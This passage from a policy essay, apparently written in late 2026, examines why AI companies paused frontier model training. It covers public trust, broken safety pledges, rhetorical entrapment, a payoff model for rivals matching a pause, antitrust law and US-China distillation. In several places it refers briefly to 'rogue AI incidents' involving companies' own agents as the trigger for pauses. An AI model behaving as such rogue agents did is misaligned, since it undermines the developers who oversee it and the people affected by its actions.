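All four polls came after the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in August, and the AP-NORC interviews were under way when news of OpenAI's September pause broke. But no pollster seems to have published results on whether people believed a particular pause, or on trust in a company just before and just after one. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was harming society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, but that change is within the margin of error, and several other alarming events happened between the two polls.

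No published poll appears to have tested the reaction to Amodei's November announcement either. Before the announcement, on 13 November, YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy they considered the leaders of major AI companies (YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026)). If YouGov repeated the question, the first result would be a baseline, though Anthropic also listed its shares between that poll and the announcement, which could have affected opinion too.

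### Promises that became expensive

People who distrust a company often have particular broken promises in mind. Anthropic's best-known reversal was a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pausing development if it could not make its models adequately safe. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

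Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would help nobody. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace, and that tests for dangerous capabilities had produced less clear results than it expected. These arguments may be right. But competitors already existed in 2023, when the promise was unlikely to require any sacrifice soon, and Anthropic withdrew it when its models were much closer to being dangerous.

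Nine months later, Anthropic delayed a model during a close race, although its new policy did not require the delay. The February change is therefore weak evidence that the delay was a pretence. It is a stronger reason to doubt Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, because the company has already rewritten one such promise for competitive reasons.

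Critics had noticed other inconsistencies at Anthropic. Hashim wrote in Transformer that Amodei warned of takeovers by undemocratic countries with large data centres while letting such countries invest in his company. Hashim also said that Anthropic had watered down AI bills. These inconsistencies give people who already doubt Amodei a reason to keep doubting him, though they don't make his warnings false.

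OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has had a similar exit clause since April 2025, which allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Earlier, in July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team studying how to control superintelligence. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that year that the team had never received that much computing power.

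In February 2025, Google revised its principles to remove a promise not to build AI for weapons. Its executives cited global competition and argued that democracies should lead in AI, much as Amodei does. The next month, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro but did not publish the model's safety documentation until weeks later, although it had promised governments such reports for major releases. Google described the first release as experimental.

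Zuckerberg committed Meta to open-source AI in 2024, and a year later wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released. That could be read as caution or as protection of a valuable product, and so could most of the 2026 pauses. Court filings that Transformer mentions also show that he ignored safety staff who warned against letting minors talk to AI companions. Olson calls Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on what people may post, "largely toothless" and treats it as the leading example of failed self-regulation in the technology industry.

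Elon Musk's record is the most directly relevant to pauses. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, and he had incorporated xAI earlier that month. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety policy and said the final version would follow within three months, but it took about six.

Publishing a document late is weak evidence about whether a company would secretly continue a training run. How companies handled promises that became hard to keep is better evidence, and they dropped or failed to keep several of those. But OpenAI slowed Astra when its framework required it, and Anthropic held back Mythos for four months. This record gives an audience more reason to believe a company that says it has stopped something than one that says it will stop in some future emergency.

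### Staff, investors and officials

Employees can often see for themselves whether a training run has stopped, so they tend to doubt their leaders' motives and whether the pause is long enough. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, according to The Straits Times. A colleague who agrees with him could know that the six-week delay is real and still think it far too short. Many employees also own shares in the company, which gives them a reason to think well of it.

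Investors have less need to judge sincerity, because a delay affects revenue whatever the reason for it. Global markets dipped on 14 September, after four leading AI companies endorsed a possible pause, and Olson attributes the dip to worry that a slowdown would hurt economic growth. Traders evidently thought the companies might mean it. The rise in Anthropic's shares in November is consistent with this, since a delay at one company threatens the economy much less than a slowdown across the industry.

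Other businesses are wary because they are potential competitors or use cheaper models. The chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft, Jensen Huang and Satya Nadella, have embraced open models. Chinese start-ups made most of the best ones, and some American companies use them to save money. Olson writes that an attempt to control AI could lead to restrictions on these models, and that many businesses might revolt. These businesses could believe Anthropic's announcement and still oppose it as a step towards rules that would raise their costs.

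Officials usually make such judgements with advisers, which may make them slower to change their minds. In a large experiment that Kertzer describes, groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and revised them less in response to new information, so first impressions may have mattered more than any later signal. The comparison with AI is loose because the experiment concerned resolve rather than sincerity. But if the pattern carries over, officials who had decided in 2025 that Anthropic wanted regulatory capture would be unlikely to change their minds because of a six-week delay.

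Public opinion gives them only a modest reason to reconsider. Sixty-seven percent of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But Democrats had almost no advantage on the issue: 23 percent trusted Democrats more, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent said neither party could do a good job.

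Chinese officials have stronger grounds for suspicion than most Americans do. Amodei asked for export controls and wrote that democracies should keep their AI lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they could slow down. In September 2025, Anthropic also stopped serving companies under Chinese control, wherever they were based. Chinese officials' distrust of a pause by Anthropic would make sense even without reactive devaluation.

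Chinese developers can judge the technical side better than most audiences. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing would fall from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026, while the share for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, would rise from about 5 to 55 percent. An engineer who knew this might see Anthropic's pretraining delay as a halt to a fairly small part of the work. That view would somewhat understate the delay's importance, because post-training improves a model that pretraining has to produce first.

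### How large a lead would be enough

In an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian also examines why Americans find a slowdown hard to accept. During a trip to Washington, several people told Qian that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concluded from American policy that the United States implicitly treats a larger lead as always better.

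Evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. Qian argues that people keep saying China is about to catch up because they look for advantages the evaluations might have missed. For instance, they point to its large supply of engineers, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. They also mention that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips.

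Qian thinks people first fear losing and then choose evidence to fit that fear, often by treating a Chinese government plan as if China had already carried it out. The hawks in the experiments by Kertzer and colleagues behaved similarly. Qian's evidence is less systematic, since it comes from a few conversations and a reading of public debate.

The fear may also be more reasonable than Qian allows. A lead of a few months could disappear quickly if someone stole a model's weights, and a person who thinks a Chinese lead would be catastrophic might sensibly want a large margin. But that person should be able to say roughly how many months would be enough. If the answer grows whenever the lead does, Qian is right that the measured gap isn't what worries them.

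When Reuters/Ipsos asked Americans to choose which was more important, 73 percent chose developing AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. CBS News, which did not require a choice, found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, although they also wanted development to slow down.

Since February, Anthropic's willingness to pause has depended on having a "significant" lead. If the company does not say how many months that means, outsiders cannot tell when the condition has been met. And if Anthropic shares Washington's anxiety, it may never feel far enough ahead to pause.

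## When a pause moves rivals and when they ignore it

Most of the argument about the 2026 pauses concerns the companies' motives, but someone who wants AI development to slow down might care more about the pauses' effects. Even if Anthropic delayed a model to please investors, the model is still late, and the announcement may make it harder for Anthropic to hurry later or for OpenAI to refuse to slow down. The American offer of August 1958 gives this view some support, because Dulles recommended a halt while still doubting Khrushchev's sincerity.

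Judging a pause by its effects doesn't always favour the company that announced it. An insincere pause does harm if legislators take it as a reason to drop a bill, and even a sincere one does harm if a more careless company takes the lead. Motives still help predict what a company will do once attention fades, but on this view they matter less than whether the announcement commits the company to anything and whether anyone else stops.

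### Promises that bind insincere people

In the 1990s the political theorist Jon Elster wrote about the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". He had studied the assemblies that wrote the American and French constitutions in the late eighteenth century, where delegates who wanted something for themselves had to argue that it was good for everybody. Elster thought this pretence limited what they could ask for. A principle that matches the speaker's interests too neatly looks suspicious, so he may have to propose a version that goes partly against them. Once he has stated the principle in public, he looks like an opportunist if he drops it when it becomes inconvenient.

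AI executives have made several statements that others could hold them to. Altman said in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News. He may only have wanted to reassure people, but if OpenAI drops a safeguard because a competitor is catching up, its employees can quote him. Amodei wants a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Anthropic itself waits 14 days, so legislators can ask why it doesn't adopt the longer wait now.

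A public promise restrains a company only if someone penalizes the company for breaking it. In February Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause, and nine months later it completed the largest stock-market listing on record.

In *The Community Trap* (2001), the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig described how other people can use such statements. In the 1990s, several European Union members expected to lose money or influence if poorer countries from central and eastern Europe joined. But for decades the members had said their community was open to all European democracies. Supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of this, and the opponents could not openly refuse without discrediting themselves. Schimmelfennig called this rhetorical entrapment. Membership talks with the first group of eastern countries opened in 1998.

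It worked because the reluctant governments had made the promises themselves and had to keep working with the people who quoted them. American AI companies are in a similar position, since they recruit from the same pool of researchers and their leaders have signed many of the same statements. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on job candidates telling rival companies which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates cite these practices to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which leads rivals to overestimate how much recruits care. If he is right, a rival may adopt a good practice because of that overestimate.

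### When it pays to match

A simple model shows when this kind of pressure might make a rival stop. Let *A* be the penalty the rival would suffer if its whole audience punished it for refusing, and let *q* be the share of the audience that would actually do so. Let *r* be the benefit to the rival from reducing its own risks, and *g* its gain from continuing. The rival matches the pause if

*qA* + *r* > *g*.

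With *A* = 10, *r* = 2 and *g* = 6, the rival matches the pause when 10*q* + 2 is greater than 6, that is, when *q* is greater than 0.4.

This condition does not depend on the announcer's sincerity. Someone who thinks Anthropic delayed a model for publicity can still fear OpenAI's next model and want OpenAI to stop too. A person who distrusts every AI company may be especially keen to punish one that refuses to stop. So *q* can be high even among people who doubt the announcer's motive. But they have to believe the announcer has stopped, because otherwise the rival can answer that there is nothing to match.

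However, *q* includes only people who would respond to a refusal, for example by resigning, cancelling a subscription or voting for a stricter law. If 60 percent of an audience wants a rival to stop and a third of them would act, *q* is 0.2. The left side of the condition is then 4, and the rival does not pause. A poll showing a majority for slower development can therefore overstate the pressure on a company.

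A pause also changes the other quantities. If the leader pauses, the next company has a chance to overtake it, which could raise *g* from 6 to 8 and the required *q* from 0.4 to 0.6. Entrapment lowers the required *q*, because a company that has praised restraint looks worse when it refuses to practise it. If that raises *A* from 10 to 16, the required *q* falls from 0.4 to 0.25.

A rival can also offer something less demanding than a halt. Suppose *q* is 0.2 and *A* is 10, so that a company loses 2 by refusing any request. It might lose only 0.5 by endorsing a slowdown in public, so it will endorse one. Admitting outside evaluators might mean a loss of 2 but reduce its risks by 0.5, which makes it just worth doing. A halt that means a loss of 6 and reduces risks by 2 is not worth doing. These figures are invented, and a small request would probably provoke a smaller penalty than a large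 one. But unless the penalty for refusing rises as steeply as the loss from complying, we should expect many endorsements, fewer pledges and very few halts.

### Kennedy's pledge of June 1963

President Kennedy made the kind of gesture this view favours in a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and would not be the first to resume. Soviet newspapers printed the speech. On 2 July Khrushchev said he was ready to ban all but underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed on a treaty ten days later.

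Kennedy gave up little with his pledge. Both countries had finished large atmospheric test series at the end of 1962, and the pledge still allowed underground testing. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the exchange of gestures that followed in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), thought the Americans had enough data from earlier tests to keep them busy. He thought Khrushchev also gave up little when he announced in June 1963 that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers, since it was probably about to phase them out anyway. Etzioni still believed the gestures had improved relations, because each government had answered the other in public and neither had used the pause to gain an advantage.

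Other causes contributed at least as much. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev, and Khrushchev was quarrelling with China. Before Kennedy made the pledge, the two leaders and the British had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, which he announced in the same speech. Leaving underground tests out of the treaty also removed the dispute over inspections that had blocked agreement for years. The pledge probably helped the talks start in a good atmosphere, but it's hard to believe that it alone would have produced a treaty in little more than six weeks.

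In the model, *g* was low for both governments because they had just tested and could keep testing underground. The crisis had also raised *r*. With *g* at 3 and *r* at 2.5, any *q* above 0.05 would have been enough. France and China had less advanced weapons and more to gain from testing. Neither signed the treaty, and China exploded its first bomb in the open air the following year.

### What the other companies did in 2026

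Within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement in August, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped part of its own reinforcement learning. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the July employees' letter for both pauses. But rogue AI incidents had prompted the letter, and each company had had incidents of its own. The incidents could have led to both the letter and the pauses, even if neither influenced the other.

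Siegler compared that August to a motor race under a caution flag, when every driver slows down and nobody may overtake. He admitted that the AI companies had no formal agreement, so any of them could have pulled ahead. He also cited a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, for an industry body to test them. Companies that expected such checks had another reason to be careful that summer, whatever their rivals were doing.

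Anthropic may have copied OpenAI's disclosure more than OpenAI's pause. Anthropic's summer pause had lasted several weeks by the time the company described it, so it may have begun before OpenAI announced its own on 18 August. Once OpenAI had gone public, Anthropic would have looked worse if it had stayed silent and news of its pause had leaked.

The response to Amodei's essay of 12 September was much quicker. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published at 10 a.m. in Washington, Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that "the direction is correct".

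Some of what looked like a response that day predated the essay. Altman had told *Fortune* on the Friday that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do, and OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules a few days earlier. But its promise to admit embedded evaluators did copy Anthropic's. Even this modest commitment has proved hard to keep. According to Mowshowitz, companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.

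There are no reports that Google or Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, made the same promise that month. Meta's Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, although he had delayed a Muse model. Two days after the essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI, according to Qi.

No rival is known to have joined OpenAI's broad pause in late September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month. On 29 September all the large American developers signed the White House accord, which allowed them to carry on.

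OpenAI's pause may still have influenced Anthropic's next decision. OpenAI did not reveal its restart until 23 October, three days before the date of the prospectus disclosing Anthropic's delay. Unless Anthropic had private information, it probably chose the delay while it thought its main competitor was still stopped, and so had less to lose by waiting. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, noted that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by about as much as Anthropic proposed to slow itself. Anthropic's delay would then be a kind of matching, though neither company has described it that way and the dates alone can't prove it.

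When Amodei made the delay public on 30 November, his rivals replied with proposals. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits that day. OpenAI published its essay on limiting superintelligence, and Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation", according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of VandeHei and Allen's column.

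By early December, only a few days after Anthropic's halt, no competitor had announced one in response. A company might need longer to decide, but a six-week delay also makes it easy for rivals to avoid halting, because they can keep discussing common rules until it ends.

| Developer | Words | Pledges | Known halts or delays, and what preceded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Endorsed the July letter and Amodei's September essay | Embedded evaluators; White House accord | Training in August and September, after incidents with its own agents; releases, after internal tests |
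| Anthropic | Endorsed the July letter; two essays by Amodei | Embedded evaluators, before any rival; White House accord | Some RL in summer, after its own incidents; pretraining in November, without an incident by its own account |
| Google | Hassabis's support for a slowdown and for a global pact | White House accord | None |
| Meta | Zuckerberg's opposition to a coordinated slowdown | White House accord | A Muse launch, over safety and security concerns |
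| xAI | Musk's "Dario is right" | White House accord | None |
| Leading Chinese developers | None in favour of a slowdown | None | Model delays at Tencent and Z.AI in November, amid chip shortages |

If companies were imitating each other's pauses, some should have paused soon after a rival did, without an incident of their own. Only Anthropic's November delay comes close. Every other training pause followed an incident at the company that paused. The essays and announcements were much more effective at producing agreement in principle, which required very little of the other companies.

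### Antitrust law

American antitrust law gives companies a reason to talk about a pause rather than agree on one. Competitors may not agree to restrict what they produce, and a court could treat an agreement to delay new models as such a restriction, even if the companies meant well. An engineers' society once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering might be unsafe. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978 and rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

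A company may decide to pause for its own reasons, even after seeing a rival do so, but a conditional offer is legally riskier. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons. Its chief executive had told stock analysts on a public call how the company would end a price war if its only competitor cooperated, and the commission treated this as an invitation to collude. An AI company that promised to stop if named rivals stopped would be making a similar offer, though about safety rather than prices. No regulator is known to have objected to such an offer.

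Competitors are generally free to lobby for a law together, which helps explain why so many do. In August, Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" (quoted by Nolan). The government could make joint pauses easier by telling the companies in advance what it would allow, or Congress could pass a narrow exemption. Sacks is right that neither company needs an exemption to slow down alone, but they would need one, or at least some official reassurance, to promise each other that they would stay paused.

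### Washington's reluctance

In the model, governments can change both the penalty for refusing to pause and the gain from continuing. The Trump administration has mostly encouraged companies to continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that AI companies should be accountable for what they make but that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's November proposals as regulatory capture and said their fixed costs would not suit the many small custom models that businesses use. A company that paused for long could therefore expect White House criticism as well as lost sales.

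This may be changing in Congress. The Democrats' midterm victories and public concern have made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The new Congress convenes at about the time Anthropic's delay is due to end, which one commenter on StanislavKrym's post took as a sign that the delay might be a feint. The timing could be useful whether or not it is, because legislators would begin drafting bills just as Anthropic had to explain why it was ready to restart or needed longer.

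### How much Chinese progress depends on American models

Amodei argued in September that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed any further. He assumes that Chinese developers would keep their present speed, which an article in ChinaTalk questions.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months if Chinese developers could not follow American work. The institute attributes the difference between the two figures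 mainly to distillation of American models, which it thinks recovers about 6.5 months for Chinese developers.

If that is right, an American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too. If American companies kept each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese developers would wait about six months longer for its answers to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. It could even grow, because the Americans would keep improving their models in private. Followers also benefit in other ways, such as buying training environments and specialised data once they are cheaper, or hearing which research methods have worked.

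Limits on computing would reduce the Americans' lead more, but perhaps by less than one might expect. The institute's figures give American companies a sixteenfold advantage in computing and a 13-month lead. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for about three months. If the companies gave up half of their computing, they would eventually lose about three months of their lead. This assumes that each doubling matters equally and that China's supply of chips stays limited.

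There is little direct evidence for these estimates. The institute calibrated its figure for distillation partly on experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and other estimates vary a good deal. Qi cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7 percent. That gap is hard to convert into months, but it is a reason to doubt that the lead is very long. However, Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best ones private for months, so the ChinaTalk article adds two months to the American lead.

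American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards, such as hiding the model's full reasoning, have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate in recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54 percent to under 1 percent. If these defences last, Chinese developers will fall further behind, and the United States could pause for longer without losing its lead. But the pause would do less to slow Chinese developers, because they would already be learning much less from American models.

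The defences are weakest in programming. A model working on someone's software has to send its edits and commands to that person's computer, so a distiller can copy them even if the model's reasoning is hidden, then run tests to see whether the code works. Programming is also the skill a model most needs to help build its successor. Anthropic has accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks.

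The estimates describe a slowdown by all the leading American companies. If only Anthropic holds back a model, Chinese developers can learn from OpenAI's models instead. Anthropic's six-week delay also leaves its current Claude models on sale, so any effect on Chinese training would come later, when customers would otherwise have had the delayed model. Fear of China is therefore a stronger objection to a long halt by one company than to a national slowdown.

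### Whether Anthropic should stop alone

Before Anthropic's listing, people worried about AI safety were already arguing online about whether the company should stop anyway. One proposal was for Anthropic to halt all capabilities work for three months, move everyone to safety work, let outsiders check that it had done so, and ask the other companies to join in. This was an attempt at rhetorical entrapment. Its supporters thought the halt would embarrass OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose leaders had both suggested that they would stop if others did.

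The supporters' best example was the first Mythos model, which Anthropic held back in the spring because of its hacking abilities. Governments took notice, and the head of Germany's information-security agency called for a national AI safety institute. Supporters also doubted that rivals could gain much in three months, or that Anthropic staying ahead mattered so much. They argued that if aligning a very powerful model is fairly easy, a less careful company would probably manage it too, since it also wants to keep control, and that if alignment is extremely hard, Anthropic may fail too.

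Opponents answered that Anthropic could make such an announcement only once, and that it was very unlikely to set off a global pause. They preferred that the company keep gaining customers, talented staff and influence with governments. Some thought a halt would work better later, when researchers at more companies were alarmed. Others thought Mythos differed from a general halt because people could easily understand the danger from a model that breaks into computers, and large financial institutions told the American Treasury that the danger was serious. They thought the vaguer warning behind a general halt might sound like hype, especially if Anthropic restarted three months later with little progress to report.

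The last objection seems the strongest. A clear danger that others confirm should raise *q*, while a pause that appears to achieve nothing could make the next one easier to ignore. But this objection supports preparing a halt well, with a stated problem and a list of repairs, more than it supports never attempting one. Supporters have yet to explain what Anthropic should do if nobody follows and, after three months, it has to choose between restarting and falling behind.

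Anthropic's November delay was a very limited test of the idea. It lasted half as long as the proposed halt and covered only pretraining, outsiders could not check it, and it came with requests to Congress instead of an invitation to rivals to stop. The lack of matching halts so far is therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would respond to the full proposal. An easier way to find out than stopping first could be to ask the companies' leaders in public whether they still stand by their earlier remarks.

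### What a state's pause would change

A state can stop all its companies at once. In the model, a law in effect sets *q* to 1 for every company it covers, because the government punishes each refusal, and no company has to fear that a domestic rival will overtake it during the pause. A law also removes the antitrust problem. Amodei has asked for part of this, a power to block particular models. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further, with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. After Amodei's essay, Casar wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

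A law would also reach companies that don't want to cooperate, though they might obey it only on paper. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could write a risk-report requirement that Meta or xAI would find hard to game. He notes that even Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another that it treats as its real policy. A ban on training above a set amount of computing power would be harder to game than a reporting requirement, provided that inspectors could check compliance.

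The largest difference would be abroad. Anthropic has nothing to offer the Chinese government in return for a halt, and a Chinese developer that refused to follow Anthropic would suffer little for it at home. Washington could make a promise like Kennedy's on nuclear tests, and forbid a certain kind of training for as long as China did the same. Beijing might find this awkward to refuse after years of calling for cooperation on AI. Guo said in September that all parties should jointly develop the technology for good and for everyone. Washington would be trying to trap Beijing with its own words, and Chinese officials would probably try to do the same to Washington.

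The bills that Amodei supports could undermine an offer to pause. Besides safety rules, he wants three measures that would tighten export restrictions on advanced technology such as Nvidia's AI chips. Negotiators are trying to attach these measures to a defence bill that must pass by the end of the year. If Congress passed both the restrictions and a pause, Chinese officials who see the slowdown as containment would have a stronger case. Washington could respond by offering to relax some restrictions if China accepted limits and inspections, but that would give up part of the lead that makes many Americans willing to slow down.

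A national pause would also raise the question of whether it covers the armed forces, which hardly arises when a company pauses. If the Pentagon could go on training models that Anthropic and OpenAI were forbidden to build, China would have little reason to match the halt. The ChinaTalk article suggests that the United States could regulate its companies for some time without an agreement, because its lead is large and Chinese developers depend on it. Congress could start a halt before Beijing answered, but it would probably need an answer before the halt had lasted much longer than the lead.
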